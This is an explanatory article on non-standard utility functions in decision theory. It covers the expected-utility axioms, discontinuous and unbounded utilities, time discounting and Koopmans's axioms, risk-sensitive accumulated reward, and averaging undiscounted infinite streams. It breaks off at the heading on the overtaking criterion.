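# Non-standard utility functions: accumulated, discontinuous, infinite, unbounded and asymptotic values

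## What a utility function is and what makes one standard

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions mainly to study choice under uncertainty. Expected utility theory, the dominant account of rational choice in both fields, ranks uncertain options by their average utility, weighting the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. In most textbook examples, utility is finite and rises smoothly but ever more slowly as a person gets richer.

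Many values look different from the standard kind. The good in a life or a history may accumulate without end. Value may jump when a quantity crosses a threshold. One outcome may seem better than any finite amount of another, and utility may grow without limit or approach a ceiling that it never reaches. Expected utility theory can easily accommodate some of these patterns but cannot accommodate others at all. The theory assumes less than people tend to expect in some respects and more in others, so working out which patterns fit requires an exact account of its assumptions.

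### Outcomes, gambles and preferences

An outcome is everything about how things turn out that the agent cares about, including the whole course of events over time. If someone wins $100, the outcome strictly includes her total fortune and whatever else in the world matters to her (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility*, 2022). Authors usually leave out these other things when the decision does not affect them.

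A gamble is an option that yields different outcomes with given probabilities. Much of the literature calls it a lottery or a prospect. For example, a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300 is a gamble. A simple gamble is one with finitely many possible outcomes, as in this example. A certain outcome is also a simple gamble, because it has a single result with probability 1.

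A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B, A ≻ B that she considers A better, and A ~ B that she considers them equally good. When every option is certain, numbers add little to these comparisons. If an agent can compare any two of finitely many options, and her comparisons never form a cycle, we can number the options from worst to best. Any other numbering that keeps the same order works just as well. Such numbers are ordinal, like those on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, where scores of 8 for topaz and 1 for talc mean only that topaz scratches talc.

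Some economists, the ordinalists, concluded that utility was not a numerical magnitude at all. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this seriously threatened expected utility, because there is no point in averaging numbers that only rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

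The averaging therefore needs a scale on which the sizes of the gaps between outcomes are meaningful. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey saw that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal those gaps. The mathematician John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

### The four axioms

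Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not start from utility. They started from preferences over gambles and asked which preferences behave as if the agent were maximising an average. In what follows, pA + (1 − p)C stands for the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A and C may themselves be gambles, in which case the ordinary laws of probability reduce the whole thing to a single gamble over final outcomes. The axioms, in a common modern form, are these:

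- Completeness: for any gambles A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: for any C and any p greater than 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

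The words "exactly when" make Independence a two-way condition, which rules out some preferences that a one-way version would allow. Suppose an agent faces two possible outcomes, M and N. She is indifferent among all gambles that give M any chance and prefers every one of them to N for certain. She satisfies a one-way version of Independence, on which a preference between A and B carries over to the mixtures but not back again, but she violates the two-way version. No expected utility function describes her preferences, because expected utility would rise with the chance of M.

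All four axioms have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, as Completeness requires. Transitivity has a practical defence. An agent who prefers A to C, but finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to get A back, which leaves her with what she started with and less money.

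Continuity is the axiom that matters most for unusual utility functions. If an agent prefers gaining $10 to the status quo, and the status quo to death, the axiom commits her to accepting some sufficiently small chance of death for the $10. Many people feel that no chance would be small enough. The encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which is a gamble of this kind. This is a good reply about how people behave but a weaker argument about rationality, because a critic could answer that the street-crosser ignores the risk and would refuse if she attended to it. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a milder example. Under the axiom, a person who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some tiny probability of immortality to get the green pair, and the essay does not consider that willingness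 necessary for rationality. Someone who would refuse at every probability gives immortality lexical priority, meaning that sock colour affects her choice only when the options offer exactly the same chance of immortality.

Independence has attracted a different sort of counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In one version, a person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. Next comes a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise, and here many of the same people go for the larger prize. Preferring the certain money requires

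0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and preferring the larger prize in the later choice requires the same inequality the other way round. So no utility function fits both choices, whatever its shape. Changing the numbers on outcomes can capture a great many attitudes to risk, but it cannot capture this one, because here the conflict is with the averaging.

### What the theorem delivers

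Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over simple gambles satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, with one real number for each outcome, such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The expected utility of a simple gamble with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The function u is the agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Textbooks often state the result for a finite list of outcomes, but it also holds for an infinite set, provided that each gamble has only finitely many possible outcomes (Hosoya 2023, *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*).

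People usually read the theorem as showing that anyone who accepts the axioms must maximise expected utility. The converse is more informative about strange functions. If simple gambles are ranked by the expectation of any real-valued function on outcomes, the resulting preferences satisfy all four axioms. For simple gambles, then, the axioms do not restrict the function's shape. They do not settle how to rank gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, which is where much of the trouble with unbounded utility starts.

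The theorem also relies on some less obvious assumptions. One is that the agent takes the probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Another is that the agent does not care about the randomising device itself. A parent who likes the fairness of a coin toss between her children cares about how the result is reached as well as the result itself, so the theorem applies to her only if the description of each outcome includes how it was reached.

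The result does not imply that the agent feels utility or calculates with it. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used the word for pleasure or happiness, while contemporary decision theorists mostly mean a measure of preference. Philosophers still disagree over whether the numbers measure something real, such as strength of desire, or are only a convenient way to describe choices. Either way, as *VNM expected utility theory* stresses, von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes decisions rather than well-being, and it applies to whole outcomes rather than individual items, so two apples need not have twice the utility of one. For the same reason, the accumulated utility of a history, meaning the total good in it, need not equal its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

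### Measuring a utility

The continuity axiom also provides a way to measure utility. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The best outcome, Cardiff, is assigned a utility of 1, and the worst, Amsterdam, a utility of 0. She is then offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble on the other two cities, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at a chance of 3/4, the gamble has expected utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok has utility 3/4. If she were instead indifferent at a chance of 1/20, Bangkok would have utility 1/20, only slightly above Amsterdam's.

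The same procedure shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a gamble offers a 50% chance of Bangkok, a 20% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so by Independence we can swap one for the other without making the original gamble better or worse. This leaves a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with a 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.575 chance of Cardiff. This chance is also the expected utility of the original gamble. Every simple gamble can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers whichever gives her the larger chance of the best.

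If there is no best or worst outcome, the scale can be set with any two outcomes that the agent does not consider equally good. The worse one (the zero outcome) gets utility 0 and the better one (the unit outcome) gets utility 1. Suppose she prefers an outcome x to both, and is indifferent between the unit outcome for certain and a gamble that gives x with probability p and the zero outcome otherwise. Then p × u(x) = 1, so u(x) = 1/p. For example, if she is indifferent when the chance of x is one in a thousand, x has utility 1,000. An outcome worse than both reference points has negative utility. If she is indifferent between the zero outcome for certain and a gamble that gives such an outcome x with probability q and the unit outcome otherwise, then u(x) = −(1 − q)/q.

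An outcome can therefore have any finite utility, however large, and the agent's choices will reveal it. But suppose she prefers every positive chance of x, however small, to the unit outcome for certain. Then there is no probability p at which she is indifferent between the two, so there is no 1/p to assign x as its utility. In terms of preferences, this is what it means for an outcome to have infinite value, and it violates the continuity axiom.

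The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary. Had we given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have received 4, and the new function would equal 4u + 1. Two functions represent the same preferences over simple gambles if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Fahrenheit is related to Celsius in the same way, as the Celsius temperature multiplied by 9/5, plus 32. It makes no sense to call Cardiff five times as good as Amsterdam, just as 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. We can still compare gaps, because Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either scale. We cannot add one person's utilities to another's, because each person's zero and unit are set arbitrarily and independently.

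Changing the zero and unit of a utility function preserves the features that matter for unusual values. If the function has a ceiling, a jump or a steady flattening, it has that feature on every permissible scale. Ordinal utility permits any relabelling that preserves the order of outcomes, which can destroy these features. For example, let x be money in thousands of dollars. The functions x and 1 − e^(−x) rank amounts of money identically, but the first grows without limit and the second never reaches 1. Suppose an agent can take $1,000 for certain or a gamble with an even chance of $3,000 or nothing. An agent with utility x takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 1.5, compared with 1 for the certain money. An agent with utility 1 − e^(−x) takes the certain money, which has a utility of about 0.63, compared with about 0.48 for the gamble.

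### What "standard" can mean

Authors have not settled on a single definition of a standard utility function, and the word "standard" covers two separate sets of requirements. The axioms require that each outcome have one finite real number as its utility and that the agent rank gambles by expected utility. Because utilities are real numbers, no outcome can have infinite value and no two outcomes can be incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of rival theories treats each exclusion as a point on which the standard theory can be challenged.

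Economists typically also want utility to increase with wealth, to change continuously with it, and to be concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Concavity makes an agent averse to risk. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the value of extra money diminishes as wealth grows. In his example, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper may not. Some models also require the function to be differentiable, or the value of an extra dollar to shrink towards zero as wealth grows. Some theorists want utility to be bounded, meaning that it stays between two fixed finite numbers. These may all be sensible assumptions about money, but none of them follows from the four axioms.

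Fields also differ in the conditions they require of a utility function. *Convex duality and Orlicz spaces in expected utility maximization* (2017), a paper in mathematical finance, defines a utility function as one that is concave and non-decreasing and meets two technical conditions. Such a function can go flat at a "bliss point", beyond which more money adds nothing. It can also equal minus infinity below some minimum level of wealth, and it can jump only at that minimum.

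Assigning bankruptcy a utility of minus infinity rules it out, because any positive chance of bankruptcy makes expected utility minus infinity. But an infinite value violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which require finite utilities. An economist can satisfy the axioms by restricting outcomes to wealth levels with finite utility. The logarithm, the most familiar utility function, needs this restriction because log x falls without limit as x approaches 0. It is therefore a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function only when wealth is positive. A function that is 0 for failing an exam and 1 for passing it needs no such restriction, although finance textbooks would not call it well-behaved.

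Boundedness also works poorly as the definition of a standard utility function. Economists constantly use the family (x^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), where x is positive wealth and θ is a positive number that measures risk aversion, with log x as the function at θ = 1. Hosoya notes that every member of this family is unbounded. The function has no upper bound when θ is below 1, an upper bound but no lower bound when θ is above 1, and neither bound when θ = 1. Savage's axioms do require utility to be bounded, so a respected theory of choice excludes functions that its own users routinely work with.

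"Non-standard" also has a technical sense in mathematics, where non-standard analysis uses hyperreal numbers. These extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal members and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Some decision theorists, including Skala in 1975 and Sobel in 1996, have proposed hyperreal utilities. A function that gives some outcome an infinite hyperreal value doesn't meet the requirement that utilities be real. Most utility functions that economists would consider odd don't involve hyperreals. For example, a function that jumps at a threshold is unusual in economics but satisfies every axiom.

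### Two senses of continuity

The word "continuity" can cause a similar confusion, because the continuity axiom concerns probabilities, while the continuity of a utility function concerns outcomes. Under the axiom, as we shift probability from a worse outcome to a better one, the mixture passes through every level of goodness in between. A utility function is continuous if small changes in the outcome make small changes in utility, which requires some notion of which outcomes are close together. The axiom requires no such notion. Hosoya points out that the theorem uses no topology (no account of closeness) on the set of outcomes, and that it implies nothing about whether u is continuous.

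In the exam example, the pass mark is 50, and utility is 0 below that mark and 1 at or above it. This function is not continuous, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at 50. The agent still satisfies the continuity axiom, because her expected utility equals her probability of passing, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

A natural way to force the utility function to be continuous is to require that preferences hold in the limit. If each gamble in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first must be at least as good as the limit of the second. Gambles converge in this sense when the average they give to each bounded continuous function approaches the average under the limit. Jean-Michel Grandmont used this condition in 1972, and it rules out jumps in the utility function. The exam case violates it because scores of 49.9,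 49.99, 49.999 and so on are each worse than an even chance of passing, but their limit, 50, is better.

The condition also excludes every unbounded utility function, which its users did not particularly want. Suppose outcomes A and B have utilities 0 and 1. If utility has no upper bound, then for each n there is a prize with utility greater than 2ⁿ, and we can form a gamble that gives this prize with probability 1/2ⁿ and A otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is always above 1, so the agent prefers it to B. But as n grows, the chance of winning the prize approaches zero, and the gambles converge, in the sense of closeness just defined, to getting A for certain. The agent prefers B to A, so the preference reverses in the limit. Functions such as log x and √x therefore fail the condition even though they are continuous and the condition was meant to pick out continuous functions.

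Hosoya's remedy is to weaken the condition on preferences. He covers the set of outcomes with a growing sequence of closed regions, each inside the interior of the next (unless a region has no boundary), and requires preferences to be preserved in the limit only among gambles confined to a single region. For the logarithm, the nth region could contain the wealth levels whose logarithm lies between −n and n. Utility is bounded within each region, so gambles there cannot offer ever larger prizes with vanishing chances. Hosoya proves that, over simple gambles, this condition and Independence both hold exactly when the agent has a continuous utility function, bounded or not. The result extends to some other gambles, but not to all, because an unbounded function may have no expectation when the possible outcomes spread without limit.

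The table applies these distinctions to seven examples. The letter x stands for an amount of a single good such as money.

| Utility | One finite real number per outcome? | Bounded? | Continuous function? | Do the axioms for simple gambles allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, for x ≥ 0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| log x, for x > 0 | Yes, but not if the outcomes include x = 0 | No, in either direction | Yes | Yes |
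| 1 − e^(−x), for x ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes: it approaches 1 without reaching it | Yes | Yes |
| Step function: 0 below a threshold, 1 from the threshold upwards | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discounted sum: the good at each moment, multiplied by a weight that shrinks at a constant rate, then added up | Yes, if the good at each moment stays within fixed limits | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if histories count as close when the good they contain is close at every moment | Yes |
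| Lexical ranking: expected amount of one good first, expected amount of another only to break exact ties | No single real number will do | Does not apply | Does not apply | No: the continuity axiom fails |
| An outcome worth infinity, alongside outcomes of different finite value | No | No | Does not apply | No: the continuity axiom fails |

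## Utility that accumulates over time

Value often accumulates over time. A life contains good and bad days, and an investment may pay a return every year. Expected utility theory needs no new axioms to handle this. An outcome includes the whole course of events, so the agent can assign a utility to each complete history.

The axioms don't specify how the utility of a history depends on the good at each moment. Let uₜ be the good that the agent receives in period t, counting from period 0. The utility of a history might be the sum of these amounts, but that is an extra assumption. It could also depend on their order, or rise more and more slowly as the total grows.

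### Adding up the moments

The additive form is

U = Σ uₜ = u₀ + u₁ + … + u_T,

where T is the last period. On this formula, three days worth 5, 3 and 1 are exactly as good as three days worth 1, 3 and 5, or three days worth 3 each. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, point out that a sum leaves no room for preferring a flat course of well-being to a roller coaster with the same total.

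If each uₜ depends only on what happens in period t, preferences are also separable over time. Periods in which two histories are identical then have no effect on the preference between them, because their terms appear on both sides and cancel. For example, someone's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight can't depend on whether she ate Italian food last night. Frederick and colleagues see no compelling reason to accept this restriction. Paul Samuelson, whose 1937 model made the assumption standard, also had doubts, and remarked that the wine he drank yesterday could affect his choice today between wine and milk.

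Habits cause the same difficulty, since a person used to good wine may get little from an ordinary bottle. We can keep the sum by letting uₜ depend on earlier consumption as well as today's. A second Italian dinner in a row then contributes less. But if uₜ may depend on anything that happens at any time, we can write every utility function as a sum, for instance by assigning the whole utility of the history to its last period. Additivity is therefore a substantive claim only if we have some independent account of how good each moment is.

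Adding up value over time also affects how an agent treats risk. Suppose each of two days will be either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0. In one gamble, a coin toss makes both days good or both bad. In another, the toss determines which one of the two days is good. Both gambles have an expected total of 1, so an agent whose von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the sum is indifferent between them. Another agent could prefer to be certain of at least one good day without violating any of the four axioms. If she gives utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 to histories with no, one and two good days, the gamble with one guaranteed good day is worth 0.6 to her and the all-or-nothing gamble 0.5.

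An additive utility therefore needs a further axiom. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train computer programs by trial and error using a numerical signal called reward, have looked for one because their field commonly assumes that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proposes that the agent should not care which of two histories is delayed. Suppose an event e could come before either of two histories, g and h. Without discounting, an even chance of "e, then g" or "h alone" must be exactly as good as an even chance of "e, then h" or "g alone". A sum meets this condition because e, g and h each occur with probability one half in both gambles. With discounting, the same idea applies but the probabilities are different.

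### Preferences about order

Experiments suggest that people care about the order of outcomes. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners, and 82 preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of those 82, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when offered both dinners, a month apart, 57% wanted the French one last. No pair of weights on the two months fits both majorities, because the first preference implies a larger weight on the earlier month and the second implies a larger weight on the later one.

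People also like to spread good things out. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 museum visitors to plan five Saturday nights, with a French dinner on either the first or the third and dinner at home on the others. Of the visitors, 88% chose the third Saturday. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, only 49% chose the third. Under separability, adding the lobster dinner to both plans should not change anyone's choice, so at least 39% of the visitors violated it. The dinners were imaginary and the sample was small, but the shift was large.

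Loewenstein and Prelec also built a model that allows for these preferences. For each period, they take the good that an even spread would have delivered so far and subtract the good actually delivered. The sum of these differences measures improvement, because it is positive when the agent is saving good things for later. The sum of their absolute sizes measures unevenness. The value of a sequence is then

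total + β × improvement + σ × unevenness.

Suppose a dinner at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2, and there are three weekends. With β = 1 and σ = −2, the sequence (0, 1, 0) has a utility of −0.33 and is better than (1, 0, 0), which has −2. But (1, 0, 2) has a utility of 2 and is better than (0, 1, 2), which has 1. This utility function isn't separable, but the four axioms allow it.

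Economists have mostly kept the additive form anyway because, as Becker and Boyd acknowledge, it simplifies the mathematics. Becker and Boyd survey an alternative called recursive utility, which computes the value of a consumption stream from today's consumption and the value of all later consumption, without requiring the two to be added.

### Discounting and Koopmans's axioms

The most common form of accumulated utility gives later periods less weight:

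U = Σ δᵗuₜ = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …,

where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.99, the weight falls to about half after 69 periods. The sum can be finite even if the history never ends. If each uₜ is at most 1, then U is at most B = 1 + δ + δ² + …. Everything in this series after the opening 1 is δ times the whole series, so B = 1 + δB and B = 1/(1 − δ). For δ = 0.99, the bound is 100. If no uₜ is below −1 either, U can't fall below −100.

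The bound on the total depends on the limit on each uₜ. If the good grows by 0.5% per period from a starting value of 1, each discounted term is 0.99 × 1.005 = 0.99495 times the one before, and the total is about 198. If it grows by 2%, the discounted terms grow and the total is infinite. Without discounting, even a constant stream of 1s has an infinite total, which is one reason people discount. Ord (2025) objects in *Evaluating the Infinite* that discounting also changes how we rank finite alternatives.

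Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple conditions on preferences over endless histories imply impatience for broad classes of them. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, later repaired and simplified his axioms. The two central ones are:

- Independence of early trade-offs: if two histories differ only in their first two periods, the preference between them does not depend on what they have in common afterwards.
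- Stationarity: if two histories have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves the preference unchanged. In symbols, (a, x) ≽ (a, y) exactly when x ≽ y, where a is what happens in the first period and x and y are the continuations.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also assume that preferences are complete and transitive, that the first period matters, and that some conditions on continuity and the distant future hold. All the conditions hold together exactly when the agent ranks histories by a discounted sum with a continuous, non-constant u. The discount factor is then unique, and u is fixed up to the choice of zero and unit.

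In the proof, stationarity extends the independence of early trade-offs from the first two periods to all later ones. This makes preferences separable, so the value of a history is a sum v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + …, with one term for each period. Stationarity also requires v₁ + v₂ + … to rank delayed histories just as v₀ + v₁ + … ranks the undelayed ones. This is possible only if each term's function is the previous one multiplied by the same factor δ.

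One of the conditions on the distant future requires, roughly, that sufficiently distant events make little difference. This keeps δ below 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues construct preferences with δ above 1 that satisfy all the other conditions. An agent with these preferences prefers cake to bread on any finite number of days, but prefers bread to cake for an infinite lifetime.

Koopmans's original axioms also implied, unintentionally, that u is bounded, much as Savage's do. He applied them to every possible history. If u had no upper limit, some history would contain a good worth more than 1/δᵗ in each period t. Every discounted term would then exceed 1, and the sum would be infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that Koopmans's continuity assumptions are incompatible with such histories. Their version of the axioms allows unbounded u by considering only histories whose discounted sum is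 finite.

Koopmans's theorem shows that a discounted sum puts histories that the agent gets for certain in the right order. Any increasing function of that sum gives the same order, but these functions can lead to different choices between gambles. *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) combines stationarity with axioms about gambles to derive the stronger conclusion that the agent maximises expected discounted utility.

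### The chance of surviving

A discount factor can represent an agent's chance of survival rather than a preference for the present. If she cares equally about every period in which she is alive, and survives from each period to the next with constant probability s, she has probability sᵗ of surviving t times and receiving uₜ. Her expected total is therefore Σ sᵗuₜ, which is the discounted sum with δ = s. With a survival chance of 0.99, she can expect to live for 100 periods, including the current one, and her expected total is at most 100 times the most she can receive in one period. If she also applies a discount factor of 0.99 for other reasons, the two factors multiply to 0.9801, and this bound falls to about 50 times that amount.

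The idea that a risky life makes people care less about the future dates back to at least 1834. That year the Scottish economist John Rae, quoted by Frederick and colleagues, wrote that people in safe occupations and healthy countries save more, whereas "sailors and soldiers are prodigals".

The equivalence holds only if the survival chance is constant and known, since averaging over several possible chances produces weights that do not shrink at a constant rate. The equivalence also gives the zero of uₜ a meaning. Adding 1 to uₜ in every period changes no preference when all histories have the same length, but it favours longer lives when length varies. Zero must therefore stand for a period that is no better and no worse than not being alive.

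A discount factor and an equal chance of survival can also give different expected utilities if utility is not proportional to the total. Suppose each period of life is worth 1. An endless life with a discount factor of 0.99 has a certain total of 100, while a life with a 0.99 chance of surviving from each period to the next has an uncertain total that averages 100. If the utility of a total S is 1 − e^(−S/100), the certain total has a utility of 0.632 and the uncertain one has an expected utility of 0.501.

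### Why other kinds of discounting reverse plans

With a constant discount factor δ, each day's delay reduces value by the same proportion. Good on day 31 counts δ times as much as good on day 30, both when the agent makes a plan today and when day 30 arrives. Other patterns of discounting lack this property. Suppose an agent gives good that is k days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2k), and each dollar is one unit of good. Today she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because their weighted values are about 15.3 and 14.3. On day 30, the $100 is available immediately and has a weighted value of 100, while the $110 is a day away and has a weighted value of about 91.7, so she abandons her plan and takes the $100, even though she has learned nothing new.

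This happens because each day she measures delay from that day. If she gave each calendar date a fixed weight, she would stick to her plan even if the weights followed no regular pattern. Her preferences on any single day can satisfy all four axioms, but she has a different utility function over histories each day.

Frederick and colleagues cite several studies in which people's preferences fit this pattern. The studies asked about the near and distant choices at the same time, so they are evidence that people discount short delays more steeply, but they do not show anyone abandoning an earlier plan.

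### When the past total affects choice

An agent may rank histories by their total without valuing each additional unit of good equally. Suppose its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is V = S/(S + 100), where S is the undiscounted total. V rises towards 1 without reaching it. A larger total is always better, but V is concave, so the agent is averse to risk. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) draws the same contrast for automated planning, where maximising the expected total reward corresponds to a linear utility function and sensitivity to risk corresponds to a non-linear one.

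Suppose the agent can add 50 to her total for certain, or take an even chance of adding 150 or nothing. Her choice depends on the total she already has:

| Past total | Utility with the sure 50 | Expected utility with the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/150 = 0.333 | ½ × 150/250 + ½ × 0 = 0.300 | Sure 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,050/1,150 = 0.9130 | ½ × 1,150/1,250 + ½ × 1,000/1,100 = 0.9145 | Gamble |

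The gamble has the higher average gain, 75 rather than 50. The utility curve bends enough between 0 and 150 to outweigh this advantage, but it is almost straight between 1,000 and 1,150. The agent switches to the gamble when her past total passes 50, where both options have a utility of 0.5.

Not every curved function makes the past matter. Let V = 1 − e^(−S/100), let P be the past total and let X be the good still to come. Then

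V(P + X) = 1 − e^(−P/100) × e^(−X/100).

The exponential function turns the sum P + X into a product. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) uses this property to convert additive rewards into multiplicative ones. To maximise expected utility, the agent must minimise the expected value of e^(−P/100) × e^(−X/100). The factor e^(−P/100) is positive and the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on the expected value of e^(−X/100). This is about 0.607 for the sure 50 and 0.612 for the gamble, so the agent takes the sure 50 whether her past total is 0 or 1,000.

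Linear and exponential functions are the only continuous, strictly increasing utility functions for which the past total never matters. If the past total P never matters, V(P + X) must rank gambles over X exactly as V(X) does. Two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit, so V(P + X) must equal aV(X) + b, where a is positive and both a and b may depend on P. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this equation for every P.

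### What the agent needs to keep track of

In a model of step-by-step decisions, the state is the information the agent uses to choose at each step. If utility is additive, the state can leave out the total so far, because that total adds the same amount to every option. With V = S/(S + 100), the state has to include the total. Suppose a modeller leaves it out, so that the agent always evaluates choices as if her total were 0. At the start, the best plan is to take the gamble if it is offered once her total has reached 1,000. When that happens, she will take the sure 50 instead, breaking her plan much as the agent with changing discount rates does.

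The usual remedy, which *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits to Bäuerle, Ott and Rieder, is to extend the state with a number that stores the reward accumulated so far. This also makes the utility additive again. If the reward for each step is the increase in V during that step, the rewards over a history add up to V at the end minus V at the start, because the intermediate values cancel. However, the extension makes the set of states much larger. It also has limits, as *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) lists some objectives that its step-by-step method can optimise only over a finite number of steps.

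*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, without a larger state, no reward depending only on the current step can reproduce the standard risk-averse utilities of the total, including the exponential. With exponential utility, a reward of r raises the agent's utility by e^(−P/100) × (1 − e^(−r/100)), where P is her past total. The same reward therefore adds less utility as P grows, even though she can ignore P when she chooses.

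*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a more general class of preferences, called memoryless, that includes this case. Under these preferences, the utility of a history is a reward for the first step plus a multiple of the utility of the rest, and the multiple may depend on what happened in that first step. For the exponential function, the reward is 1 − e^(−r/100) and the multiple is e^(−r/100).

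If utility is exponential and S is the discounted total, good received in period t counts only δᵗ times as much, so the agent becomes less averse to risk as time passes. With δ = 0.99, after 69 periods the sure 50 adds only about 25 to the discounted total and the prize of 150 about 75. The past total still cancels out, and without it the gamble has an expected utility of 0.264 and the sure 50 a utility of 0.221. An agent who preferred the sure 50 in period 0 therefore prefers the gamble in period 69. To choose correctly, she needs to know the date but not her past total. With V = S/(S + 100) and a discounted total, she needs to know both.

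## Endless streams of utility without discounting

Without a discount factor, most endless histories have no finite total utility. Economists represent such histories as utility streams, which list the utility in each period. The streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) both have infinite totals, so an agent who ranks histories by their sums must treat them as equally good, although the second is better in every period.

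In most of this literature each period is a generation, and a planner wants to treat all generations equally. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The mathematics is the same for a single agent who is perfectly patient, as Zame (2007) points out in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*

Ord argues that the problem also arises under weaker assumptions than an endless future. An agent with a constant chance h of dying in each period has an expected lifespan of 1/h periods. Suppose she does not know h and considers every value between 0 and 1% equally likely. Her expected lifespan is then the average of 1/h over that range, which is infinite because of the very small values of h, even though she is certain to die eventually.

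### Long-run averages

One way to compare endless streams is by their average good per period. Let x = (x₁, x₂, …) and y = (y₁, y₂, …), counting from period 1. On this rule,

x ≻ y exactly when lim inf (1/n) × [(x₁ − y₁) + … + (xₙ − yₙ)] > 0.

The expression after "lim inf" is the average lead of x over the first n periods. The lim inf is the lowest level that this average keeps returning to, or approaches, as n grows.

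The rule correctly ranks (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …), because the average lead is 1. But it counts (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …), which differ only in the first period, as equal, because the average lead after n periods is 1/n, which shrinks to zero. Even a million bad periods at the start would make no difference. The rule also counts a stream with 1 unit of good in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and nothing in between, as no better than a stream with no good at all, because its average falls to zero even though its total grows without limit.

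A harder test is the stream (1, −2, 3, −4, …), whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The average utility per period approaches 1/2 if we stop after an odd number of periods and is always −1/2 if we stop after an even number. The rule therefore can't rank this stream above or below (0, 0, 0, …).

### The overtaking criterion

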